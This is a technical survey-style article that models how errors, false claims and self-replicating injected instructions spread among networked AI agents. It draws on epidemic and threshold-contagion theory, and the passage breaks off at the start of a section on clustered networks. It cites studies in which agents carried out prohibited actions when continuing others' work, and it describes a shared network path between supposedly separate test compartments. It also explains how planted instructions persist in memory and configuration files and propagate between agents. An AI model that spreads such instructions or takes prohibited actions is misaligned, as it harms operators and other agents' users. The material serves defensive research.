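# Epidemic and complex-contagion models of how false claims and injected instructions spread among AI agents

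## Networks of AI agents and the two kinds of contagion

Contagion among AI agents is the spread of a claim, a habit or an instruction from one agent to another through the text they read and write. For example, one agent makes a mistake in its notes, a second drafts a report from the notes, and a third plans its work around the report. To predict how far such a mistake travels, researchers have borrowed models from epidemiology and sociology. Epidemiologists model infections that can pass at a single contact, while sociologists often model behaviours that people take up only after several acquaintances have done so. The two kinds of model imply different ways to arrange a network, so it matters which kind fits AI agents.

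In the study of contagion among AI agents, the agents themselves are the population, so they don't need to resemble people. Some researchers instead use language models as stand-ins for people, for example to simulate how an opinion moves through a town, and judge the simulation by how closely it matches human behaviour. Agents are also easier to study than people. Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that researchers usually have to infer from observational data how a person responds to friends. With a language model, researchers can present the same situation hundreds of times and count the answers.

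### Agents and their networks

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "agent" for a model that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through its tools and observing the outcome. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. The model's context is everything it works from at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. Contagion is possible because text from another agent enters the same context as the owner's instructions.

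*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines a multi-agent system as one with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. By that definition, ten copies of one model count as ten agents, while a single agent that consults several models internally counts as one. Copies are common in practice, but agents that share a model, a prompt or a source of evidence can make the same errors, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

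A graph can represent the network, with an arrow from agent A to agent B if B reads what A writes. A few shapes recur in the research. The counts below are for six agents with two-way links.

| Shape | Who reads whom | Links | Most steps between any two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | each agent reads its immediate neighbours in a line | 5 | 5 |
| Ring | a chain whose two ends join | 6 | 3 |
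| Star | outer agents exchange text only with a central one | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone to everyone | every agent reads every other | 15 | 1 |

Real systems mix these structures. When a lead agent hands work to sub-agents, which hand parts of it to others, the agents form a tree. *Topology Matters* (2025) includes a star whose outer agents are also linked in a ring, so they can reach each other without going through the centre. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists a shared message pool as a separate structure, in which all agents post to one board and read from it. For contagion, a pool that everyone reads is equivalent to a network that links every agent to every other, even if no agent ever addresses another.

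An agent's degree in such a graph is the number of contacts it has. A hub is an agent with far more contacts than most, like the agent at the center of a star. Clustering is the extent to which an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other. It is zero in a star and highest when every agent reads every other agent.

The effect of a biased answer depends on the shape of the network and where in it the answer starts. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced the answers of chosen agents with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed, on tasks such as predicting whether a patient would return to hospital. Decisions changed most in chains and rings, and less in densely linked networks. In a star, a biased answer from the centre changed more decisions than one from the edge. Chains may be more susceptible because each agent has few other answers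 to compare with the biased one.

All these shapes describe networks that somebody designed. That description fits when one organisation owns every agent, and roughly fits when several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. It doesn't fit what Reid and colleagues call open environments, where agents meet over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. The network on such a platform changes as agents join, leave and choose what to read.

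### Routes of transmission

The most direct route is a message, and its spread depends partly on how much of the conversation each agent sees. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared teams whose agents saw the complete message history with teams whose agents saw only part of it, from their predecessors. A self-copying instruction succeeded about 20% less often in the teams with partial histories. In those teams, a single agent that failed to pass the text on broke the chain, while agents with the full history could still see it.

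A second route is through shared files and retrieval stores (collections of documents from which agents fetch passages relevant to their tasks). An agent may read a file hours or weeks after another agent wrote it, and the two may never exchange a message.

The third route is through memory and configuration files. Many agents start each session with an empty context and reload their notes from disk. Papadopoulos and colleagues built some of their test agents this way, modeled on OpenClaw, a popular harness. Each agent had a memory file for its own notes and a configuration file whose contents the harness placed among the agent's standing instructions. Wiping the context removes a false claim made in the conversation, but a claim in the memory file can come back, and text in the configuration file returns at every start alongside the owner's instructions. For this reason, Yang and colleagues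 treat the spread of stored state separately from message transfer.

Closing one route between agents does not close the others. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which some agents, with their memory interface switched off, passed their goals on through shared files. Agents can also be connected by routes that nobody intended, which a network diagram may omit. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, in which parallel runs are supposed to be independent. In the default configuration of one coding tool, two supposedly separate compartments shared a network, and three fresh test markers crossed from one to the other intact. Cutting the receiver's network access stopped them. The researchers supplied the sender's address and no model took part, so the test shows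 that the path is usable but not whether an agent would find it.

### What spreads

Agents can make errors without being attacked. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that contradict the facts from claims that the agent's own documents don't support. Unsupported claims are easy to overlook because they may sound reasonable and may even be true.

A planted false claim has the same form, but someone intends it to spread. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), fabricators post messages and web articles, and honest agents accept the claims, remember them and republish them. Other agents then treat the republished versions as evidence, and this loop can sustain the belief after the fabricators have withdrawn.

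Conventions also spread, such as a name for something, a file format, or a way of dividing up work. Baumann and Starnini note that populations of language models develop shared conventions without anyone telling them to. A convention is neither true nor false, so fact-checking does nothing to stop it, and much of its value to an agent comes from how many others already follow it.

The last kind is an instruction or idea that leads its host to pass it on. Lee and Tiwari's self-replicating prompt contains an instruction to copy it. The "mind viruses" of Papadopoulos and colleagues are ideas or goals that agents pick up in ordinary conversation and then promote. An error spreads only through the messages agents send in their normal work, but a self-replicating prompt can also make its host send extra messages, including to agents the host had no reason to contact.

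### What counts as infected

Researchers have no test for whether a language model "believes" a claim, as virologists do for a virus, so they have to define infection by something they can observe. The sensible choice depends on what is spreading.

An agent may repeat a false claim to reject it, so Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a claim only if its output asserts the claim or draws a conclusion that would not hold without it. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) use message records to sort agents into four groups: those that have not received the claim, those that have received it but not acted on it, those that use it or pass it on as true, and those that explicitly reject it.

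It is useful to distinguish between an agent receiving a message and acting on it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents on four model set-ups carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks when they took over work already heading towards such an action. An agent that rarely starts a prohibited action can therefore still be likely to continue one. These figures include only actions the agent executed, not harmful text or failed attempts.

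For ideas and goals, an agent's memory is a better place to check for infection. In their experiment on a small team, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a second model grade each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3 and counted only a 3 as infection. They had also tried grading the whole session and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods noisy. In another experiment, agents met in pairs along a chain, and an agent counted as infected if its files held content likely to be passed forward. A separate score recorded whether the agent still held the original idea. In some chains the first measure held up while the second declined, because the agents kept spreading content that no longer matched the planted idea. Those chains would count as outbreaks under the first measure but not under the second.

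*AgentWorm* (2026) sets a stricter test for a self-replicating attack. The attack's text must be stored in the agent's core configuration file, take effect at the start of each session, and spread to other agents without further help from the attacker.

Infection rates from studies with such different tests are hard to compare. Contagion models also assume that an infected agent can infect others, but some studies measure only whether an agent becomes infected. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measure adoption by a model's one-word choice to accept or decline a claim. Their simulation then automatically shows every agent that accepts to its neighbours as an endorser, although a real agent might accept a claim and never mention it.

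### Simple and complex contagion

A simple contagion can spread through a single source, while adoption in a complex contagion requires several sources, or at least is unlikely without them. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017), a review of the human research, gives the fax machine as an example of a complex contagion. A fax machine is hard to justify buying if only one acquaintance has one, however often he mentions it, but there is good reason to buy one if several acquaintances do. Credibility can also depend on having several sources. Physicians, for example, tended to hold off from a new technology until they had seen several colleagues use it.

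Take an agent that reads four others, and suppose that *m* of the four now assert a false claim. Under simple contagion each of them has its own independent chance *p* of passing the claim on. One contact fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *m* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The agent adopts unless every contact fails, so

P(adoption after *m* contacts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

The table sets this formula, with *p* = 0.3, beside an invented threshold response in which adoption takes about three contacts.

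| Contacts asserting the claim | Simple contagion | Added by the last contact | Threshold response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

An agent's response curve plots adoption against the number of its contacts that have adopted. The simple-contagion curve rises fastest at the start, and each further contact adds less because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed to cause adoption. The threshold curve stays almost flat and then climbs steeply.

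Under both simple and complex contagion, agents adopt more often when more of their contacts have adopted, so observing this pattern does little to show which one is at work. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) distinguish the two by the chance of adoption per exposure. The contagion is complex if the third source is more persuasive than the first, and simple if it is no more persuasive, even though three sources together are still more likely to cause adoption than one. The difference can be hard to see when the chance per exposure, *p*, is small. At *p* = 0.05, the simple-contagion formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.19 for one to four sources, which is close to a straight line.

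Xie and colleagues applied a version of this formula to teams of agents, and it closely matched the observed growth of an error. However, the fitted chance per contact was 0.92 in a chain-like layout, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a decentralised network, whereas a fixed chance should not depend on the layout. Perhaps an agent with many sources is less swayed by each of them. In that case, the contacts do not act independently, and the formula describes the totals more accurately than it describes how the error passes between agents.

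### Why the difference matters for design

A cascade is a chain of adoptions that starts from a few seed agents. The reproduction number is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes when all the others are susceptible. If it is above one, a small outbreak can grow.

Niu and colleagues measured something close to a reproduction number in networks of six agents. In the first step, a seeded error produced an average of 0.67 new adoptions when each agent had two contacts, 1.33 with four, and 1.67 with five. One third of exposed contacts adopted the error in every case, so the whole increase came from the extra links. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb based on the same arithmetic. If an infected agent infects each agent it meets with probability *p*, the infection tends to grow once agents meet more than 1/*p* others, so cutting links is the natural defence.

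The arithmetic covers only agents with one infected contact, the first point on the response curve. If adoption requires at least two infected contacts, a single infected agent infects nobody and the reproduction number is zero, but two infected agents with common contacts might still set off a cascade through the whole network.

Suppose two tightly knit teams are joined by one link. Under simple contagion with *p* = 0.3, a claim that has taken over the first team has about a 30% chance of crossing the link on a single exposure, and it can then spread through the second team. If adoption takes two contacts, the claim stops at the link, because the agent at the far end hears it from only one source. An operator worried about simple contagion should remove links between distant teams, even if that leaves dense groups. Under complex contagion, the dense groups are the greater risk because several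 contacts can reinforce the same claim, so the operator might do better to scatter the links. Centola and Macy wrote in 2007, in a passage that Guilbeault and colleagues quote, that for complex contagions "too little clustering means too few wide bridges", where a wide bridge is a connection made of several parallel ties. Wan and colleagues showed that the advantage of clustering is narrower than this suggests when a lone contact has even a modest chance of success.

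An operator may also face both kinds at once. In older models, the thing spreading determines the kind of contagion. *Competing contagion processes* (2017) instead models populations that contain two types of people, citing a social network where some users changed their profiles after one exposure to a meme and others needed more. AI agents vary in a similar way. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's tests, an agent told to be trusting accepted even implausible claims from a single peer, while one told to be sceptical never accepted them. The text also matters. When one of their three contacts had shared a post, Baumann and Starnini's agents shared one particular post 82% of the time and each of three others at most 23% of the time.

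## Epidemic theory: when one contact is enough

Epidemic models treat spread as a simple contagion. They divide a population into a few states and describe how fast its members move between them. The mathematics starts from two models called SIR and SIS, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) reviews it at length.

### SIR and SIS

In the SIR and SIS models, a susceptible agent (S) becomes infected (I) through contact with an infected one. In SIR it later recovers (R) and stays immune, while in SIS it becomes susceptible again. An agent whose owner installs a filter against a planted instruction roughly follows SIR. If the owner only wipes the agent's context, SIS fits better, because the next message can bring the instruction back. In Wu and colleagues' model of agent sessions, recovery gives no lasting immunity and a reset session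 is susceptible again.

Let S, I and R be the fractions of agents in each state, and assume that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. The SIR equations are

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − μI

dR/dt = μI

New infections occur at the rate βSI, where S and I are multiplied because each infection requires both a susceptible agent and an infected one. Infected agents recover at rate μ, so an infection lasts 1/μ on average. In the SIS model, recovered agents become susceptible again, so S = 1 − I and the model reduces to a single equation, dI/dt = β(1 − I)I − μI.

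At the start almost everyone is susceptible, and both models reduce to dI/dt ≈ (β − μ)I. The infection grows exponentially if β is larger than μ, or equivalently if the reproduction number R₀ = β/μ is above the epidemic threshold of one.

Suppose an infected agent infects 0.3 others per hour and stays infected for five hours. Then R₀ is 1.5. Under SIS, the infection settles where new infections balance recoveries, at I = 1 − 1/R₀, so a third of the agents are infected at any time. Under SIR, it reaches about 58% of the agents in total and then dies out because too few susceptible agents remain. If owners cleaned up infected agents after two and a half hours, R₀ would be 0.75 and the infection would die out under either model.

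These equations describe averages in a large population, but many agent teams have five or six members. Even with R₀ at 1.5, the first infected agent may recover before it infects anyone. In the simplest random version of the model, an outbreak from one infected agent dies out early with probability 1/R₀, which is two-thirds in this case.

An infection can still do harm when its reproduction number is below one. In Wu and colleagues' model, if all sessions are alike, the average cascade below this threshold includes 1/(1 − R₀) sessions, counting the seed, or four at R₀ = 0.75. A session in the model can also go wrong without any contact. If this happened once in 10,000 decisions, a system that made a million decisions would produce about 100 seeds and, at four sessions per cascade, about 400 affected sessions, even though every outbreak died out.

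### The contact matrix

Agents on a network can only catch an infection from the agents they read. To include this, write *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *x*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* is infected. The SIS equation becomes

d*x*ᵢ/dt = β(1 − *x*ᵢ) Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − μ*x*ᵢ

where β is now the rate of transmission over one link. A small infection grows if βΛ > μ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix, the table of all the *a*ᵢⱼ. The threshold for β/μ is therefore 1/Λ.

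The eigenvalue Λ measures how strongly a network multiplies whatever circulates in it. In a star with one agent in the centre and five around it, the central agent exposes five others, and each of them exposes the centre in return. Exposures therefore grow fivefold every two steps, or by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.24 per step, which is the star's Λ. The table gives Λ for the six-agent shapes described earlier, with two-way links.

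| Shape | Average degree | Largest eigenvalue Λ | Threshold for β/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.67 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Star | 1.67 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Everyone to everyone | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

The chain and the star have the same number of links, but the star has the lower threshold, and the gap widens as the networks grow. In a star with 100 outer agents, Λ is 10, although the average agent has fewer than two contacts. Large real networks show the same pattern. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) lists an email network of 265,214 addresses with a largest eigenvalue of 103. Its counts of addresses and links give an average of fewer than three contacts per address.

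For the SIS model, the eigenvalue rule is exact below 1/Λ, where an infection must die out quickly. By a bound that Pastor-Satorras and colleagues quote, an infection in a network of 1,000 agents at half the threshold lasts, on average, at most 16 average infectious periods. Above 1/Λ the rule is approximate, because it treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent. In some networks the infection might persist only around the largest hubs. The rule is less reliable for the SIR model. The star's eigenvalue, for example, counts infections that pass from the outer agents back to the centre, which can't happen once the centre is immune.

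One-way pipelines are a more serious exception, and they are common in agent systems. Xie and colleagues derived the same condition, βΛ > μ, for teams of language models. The layouts they fitted their equations to included a chain of five agents in which each reads only its predecessor. Nothing can circulate in such a chain, so Λ is zero and the condition predicts no growth for any β. The tracer still reached 92% of the agents on average. The threshold describes whether growth can continue, but an error can travel the length of a pipeline with only one successful transfer at each step. For a short pipeline, the chance of transmission at each step is more useful than the threshold.

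Xie and colleagues fitted a recovery rate between 0 and 0.025 per round, which puts any layout with loops far above the threshold. For five agents who all read each other, βΛ/μ is about 59, though they advise against relying on this ratio when recovery is close to zero. The experiment gave the agents little chance to recover, since each run lasted five rounds and the "error" was a random codeword with no meaning to dispute. The close fit shows that the equations can describe how text gets copied through a team, but it is weaker evidence about false claims, which agents may examine and reject.

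### Unequal degrees

Hubs lower the threshold because they are both easier to infect and more infectious. An agent with ten times as many two-way contacts as another has ten times as many chances to catch an infection and ten times as many to pass it on. Its contribution to the spread therefore grows with the square of its degree. If links are otherwise random, the threshold for β/μ is

⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩

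where ⟨*k*⟩ is the average degree and ⟨*k*²⟩ the average of the squared degrees.

If 100 agents have four contacts each, the threshold is the average number of contacts divided by the average squared number of contacts, or 4/16 = 0.25. If 90 of the agents instead have two contacts and the other ten have 22, the average is still four, but the average square rises to 52 and the threshold falls to about 0.08. The same infection could be well below the threshold in the first network and well above it in the second.

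*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, studies networks in which the share of nodes with *k* contacts falls as a power of *k*, so a few nodes can have a very large number of contacts. When the exponent is between 2 and 3, the average squared degree keeps rising as the network grows, which pushes the epidemic threshold toward zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated SIS on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes with an average degree of six and found no threshold. By comparison, if every node had exactly six contacts, an infection would need β/μ above about 0.17 to persist.

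But infections that survive at low spreading rates reach only a small share of the network. For this network, their formula for the infected share is approximately 2e^(−μ/(3β)), which gives 7% at β/μ = 0.1 and only 0.25% at 0.05. They thought this could explain why some computer viruses persisted for months while infecting only a tiny fraction of computers. In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, most strains disappeared within two months, but the rest had characteristic lifetimes of roughly 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. An ordinary epidemic model can produce such low, lasting levels only if every virus happens to have a spreading rate just above the epidemic threshold.

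The match is suggestive, but Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani inferred the network's shape from the fact that many viruses travelled by email, without measuring who exchanged files with whom. The result also depends on more than the list of degrees. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, Eguíluz and Klemm found that high clustering combined with correlations between neighbours' degrees can restore a threshold, and that the Internet has both features. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani recover the usual threshold when very large degrees are exponentially rare.

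Real networks are finite, so the largest hub has a finite degree and the threshold is above zero, though it may still be very low. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues warn that a calculation that ignores unequal degrees can overestimate the threshold tenfold or more. Among agents, the direction of connections also matters, because context length limits how many others an agent can read but not how many can read it. An agent that has a million readers but reads nobody is dangerous only if the infection starts there. An agent that also reads widely can pick up a claim from many sources and pass it on to its many readers.

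### A model of claims and corrections

SIR and SIS cannot represent an agent that hears a claim and rejects it without ever spreading it, but the model of Niu and colleagues can. It follows one verifiably false claim through the four groups of agents described earlier, which they call susceptible, exposed, infectious and corrected. An operator can tell the groups apart using only message logs, and so can in principle estimate every rate from those logs. The table uses *r* for a rate that the paper writes as ν, because ν is easily confused with *v*.

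| Rate | Change of state | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| *T*ᵢⱼ | susceptible to exposed | agent *i* receives the claim from agent *j* |
| σ | exposed to infectious | the agent asserts the claim, relies on it or sends it on as true |
| *r* | exposed to corrected | the agent rejects the claim before passing it on |
| γ | infectious to corrected | the agent rejects a claim it had been asserting |
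| *v* | susceptible to corrected | the agent checks the claim before any contact sends it |
| ω | corrected to susceptible | the evidence against the claim is no longer available to the agent |

An operator could estimate a rate by dividing the number of changes by the total time agents spent in the starting state. For example, 20 adoptions in 100 agent-hours of exposure would give σ = 0.2 per hour. The last rate has no counterpart in SIR. An agent can reject a claim on Monday and be open to it again on Tuesday if its context has been cleared and its files contain no note of the correction.

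The invasion factor plays the role of the reproduction number and is calculated from three quantities. The first is the share of agents that are susceptible before the claim arrives. Agents leave this state at rate *v* and return at rate ω, so the share is ω/(*v* + ω). The second is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim before rejecting it, σ/(σ + *r*). The third is the expected number of times an infectious agent *j* exposes contact *i*. Agent *j* does so at rate *T*ᵢⱼ for an average time of 1/γⱼ, so the expected number is *T*ᵢⱼ/γⱼ.

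Multiplying the three gives the expected number of adoptions that agent *j* causes in agent *i*:

*K*ᵢⱼ = ω/(*v* + ω) × σ/(σ + *r*) × *T*ᵢⱼ/γⱼ

with *v*, ω, σ and *r* taken for the receiving agent. The invasion factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these numbers. Below one, a small amount of the claim dies out in the averaged equations; above one, it grows. How long an agent hesitates in the exposed state makes no difference to the factor. Only the odds of adoption against rejection count.

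When all agents and links are alike, the first two quantities combine into one susceptibility, *q*. Suppose agents check the claim in advance at a rate of 0.1 per hour and lose the correction at the same rate, so half of them are susceptible. If susceptible agents that are exposed adopt the claim at 0.2 per hour and reject it at 0.1, two thirds of them adopt it, and *q* = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If each link carries τ exposures during an infectious episode and each agent has *k* contacts, the invasion factor is *q*τ*k*.

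Measures that an operator might group together as "fact-checking" change different terms in the formula. Making stored corrections last twice as long halves ω, which in this example reduces the susceptible share from a half to a third. Faster retraction raises γ and so lowers τ. The same reduction in the factor could require very different amounts of resources depending on which rate an operator changes.

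### Broadcasting and dividing attention

Adding links to a network may raise the invasion factor, depending on whether an agent with an extra contact sends more in total or sends less to its other contacts.

Niu and colleagues first fix the exposure per link at τ = 0.12. With *q* = 1/3, the factor is 1/3 × 0.12 × 16 = 0.64 when each agent has 16 contacts, and 1.20 when it has 30. It reaches one at 25 contacts. They then fix each sender's total at 1.8 exposures, divided among its contacts. Each link carries 0.1125 exposures with 16 contacts and 0.06 with 30. The number of contacts cancels, so the factor is 1/3 × 1.8 = 0.6 in both cases.

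To test how well these factors predict outbreaks, they ran 21,000 random simulations of the model on networks of 32 agents with equal degrees. The simulations used no language model. A run counted as an outbreak if at least seven agents had become infectious at some point. The table gives four results with fixed exposure per link. Its last column applies the simple formula above, in which the probability that an outbreak takes off from one seed is 1 − 1/R₀ if R₀ is above one and zero otherwise.

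| Susceptibility *q* | Contacts | Invasion factor | Simulated outbreaks | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% | 17% |
| 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% | 22% |
| 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% | 58% |

The agreement is good well above the threshold. Near or below it, some cascades reach seven agents by chance and then stop. In a network of this size, there is no sudden jump when the factor reaches one. An operator who kept the factor at 0.64 would still see about one seed in 22 spread to seven agents or more.

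With a fixed budget, the frequency of outbreaks still varied with the number of contacts, from 15.8% to 28.2% at *q* = 2/3, although the invasion factor was always 1.2. This may be partly because a sender with few contacts uses more of its budget on agents that have already heard the claim. The calculation for the first moments of an outbreak ignores this repetition.

The realistic convention depends on the channel. An agent that posts to a shared board broadcasts. Its post can reach a new reader without becoming less visible to the others, so every reader adds to the factor. An agent that can hold only ten conversations a day is closer to a fixed budget, and doubling its contacts halves the time for each. If each agent reads a fixed number of messages, divided among its sources, adding sources doesn't raise the factor either. This would also hold on a board if agents read only a small sample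 of the posts.

The budget result also applies when agents have unequal numbers of contacts, so hubs with a fixed budget do not lower the epidemic threshold. A hub with 1,000 contacts transmits no more in total than an agent with two. The vanishing threshold of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani depends on hubs transmitting at full strength over every link. That is a strong assumption for people, who have limited time, but often a fair one for software that sends the same message to everybody. A hub's position can still affect how far and how fast a cascade spreads.

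Little evidence from real agents supports the model. In the six-agent measurements described earlier, adoptions rose in proportion to the number of contacts, with exposure per link held fixed. Nobody has yet tested the budget result in the same way. Niu and colleagues also weigh the danger of added links against the accuracy that agents gain from comparing answers.

### A precedent in computer malware

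Researchers have fitted epidemic equations to self-spreading software before. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers after it appeared in 2017. Chernikova and colleagues ran it in an isolated network of 51 virtual machines, under 15 settings that varied how intensively and how often infected machines searched for others. They counted a machine as infected from its first attempt to attack another.

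The usual models fitted poorly because the machines were not steadily infectious. An infected machine would attack, go quiet for an irregular time and attack again. The researchers therefore added a dormant state D to the SIR model and called the result SIIDR (susceptible, infected, infected dormant, recovered). Machines fall dormant at rate *a* and wake at rate *w*:

dI/dt = βSI − μI − *a*I + *w*D

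dD/dt = *a*I − *w*D

The equations for S and R are the same as in the SIR model. SIIDR fit best on 14 of the 15 traces, by a measure that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better on this measure, and in one typical trace they were −121 for SIIDR, −87 for a model with an exposed state, −35 for SIR and 104 for SIS. The exception was the slowest setting, where the worm did almost nothing and then infected seven machines at once.

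Dormancy leaves the reproduction number at β/μ. In this model a machine recovers only while active, so it spends the same total time attacking however often it goes quiet. Dormancy does change the timing of attacks, and a quiet period may look like the end of an outbreak. An AI agent with a planted instruction in its memory file could behave similarly, doing nothing between sessions and resuming when it starts again. A count of actively spreading agents would miss it while it is idle. But if its owner can clean the file during that time, dormancy could lower the reproduction number.

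The study also shows that a model can fit an infection curve well even when its rates are uncertain. Each trace ended with only five to ten infected machines. For one setting, the estimated transmission rate was 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.26, and for some traces, quite different combinations of rates fitted the same curve. Chernikova and colleagues suggest recording the other states as well as the number of infections. For agents, this would mean logging who received a claim and who rejected it, as the model of Niu and colleagues requires.

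### Assumptions that agents may break

The equations assume constant rates, so an infected agent is as likely to transmit in its tenth hour as in its first. WannaCry violated this assumption, and agents that wake on a schedule or work in rounds probably do too. The rates may also shift as a conversation develops. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) allows for this with a table of influences that can change from round to round. The boundary is again where the table's largest eigenvalue equals one, but a system may be below it in one round and above it in the next.

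A second assumption is that the infection stays the same as it spreads. A worm copies itself exactly, but agents summarise and paraphrase. In Wu and colleagues' model, the chance of adoption depends on how much of the original text survives and whether it still contains a complete action to carry out. Suppose the first infected agent infects 1.5 others on average, but every retelling makes the claim a fifth less persuasive. Agents in the next three generations infect 1.2, 0.96 and 0.77 others each. The outbreak grows for two generations and then shrinks, even though a measurement at the first step would have put it well above the threshold. Retelling could also make a claim more persuasive, if the versions that survive are the ones agents find easiest to believe.

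Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to accept or reject the same things, and Wu and colleagues note that shared causes of failure and repeated contacts can shift the threshold. When one exposure leads to adoption a third of the time, ten exposures convert 98% of agents if each exposure is an independent chance. But if a third of the agents always accept the claim and the rest never do, ten exposures convert the same third as one. A test with a single exposure gives the same result in both cases, so an operator has to expose the same agents repeatedly to tell them apart.

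Contacts may also reinforce each other, which would make the models err in the other direction. To find the threshold, the models all drop the terms in which two infected contacts act together, because an agent rarely has two infected contacts at the start of an outbreak. But if a single contact is never enough to infect an agent, those terms account for all of the spread.

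## Threshold theory: when several contacts are needed

In threshold models, an agent adopts a claim only after enough others have done so, a case the epidemic equations leave out. Sociologists first used these models for crowds, where everyone can see everyone else. Later models applied the same rule to networks, where the arrangement of links can determine whether anything spreads.

### Granovetter's crowd

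Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Rumours are one of his examples. Some people repeat a rumour after hearing it once, while others wait until they have heard it from several people.

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window unprompted, one has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first person's broken window brings in the second person, those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

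Let F(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = F(*r*(*t*))

and the riot stops growing when F(*r*) = *r*. The outcome depends on the whole distribution of thresholds. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 people. By this equation, about four people riot if the standard deviation is 12, and all 100 riot if it is 13. An operator who knew only the average threshold of a group of agents could not tell these cases apart. Nor does a claim that died out prove that the agents are sceptical, since one more credulous agent might have changed the result.

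### Watts's cascade condition

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, applies the threshold rule to a network where each agent sees only its own contacts. An agent adopts once a fraction φ of its contacts have adopted, and it never reverts.

If the seeds are few and the links random, an agent next to a seed almost never has a second adopting contact, so the claim can start spreading only through agents that a single contact can convert. Watts calls these agents vulnerable. An agent with *k* contacts is vulnerable if φ is at most 1/*k*. With φ = 0.18, an agent with five contacts is vulnerable because one contact is 20% of the total, but an agent with six is not, because one contact is only 17%.

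A large cascade is possible if

Σₖ *k*(*k* − 1) ρₖ *p*ₖ > *z*

where *p*ₖ is the share of agents with *k* contacts, ρₖ is the share of those agents that are vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of contacts. The condition is easier to read after dividing both sides by *z*. A random link leads to an agent with *k* contacts with probability *kp*ₖ/*z*. If that agent is vulnerable, it adopts and exposes its other *k* − 1 contacts. The sum divided by *z* is thus the average number of new exposures that each exposure causes. It plays the role of the reproduction number, and the claim can spread widely if it is above one.

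The table gives this number for networks in which every pair of agents has the same chance of a link.

| Average number of contacts | One adopting contact always suffices | 18% of contacts must adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 0.34 |

Each added link helps a claim spread under simple contagion. Under a fractional threshold, it also makes the two agents it connects harder to convert, so large cascades occur only when there are between about one and six contacts per agent. Watts found nearly the same range in simulations with 10,000 agents.

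Networks near the upper end of the window can look safer than they are, because most seeds reach hardly anyone. Occasionally, however, a seed sets off the connected group of vulnerable agents. The remaining agents then see several adopters at once, and almost the whole network converts. This happened once in a set of 1,000 trials near that end of the window, so an operator who tested a few hundred seeds would probably have concluded that the network was stable.

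### A ring and a random network

Watts's random networks have few groups of agents with contacts in common. In a clustered network, a claim can spread even if no agent is vulnerable.

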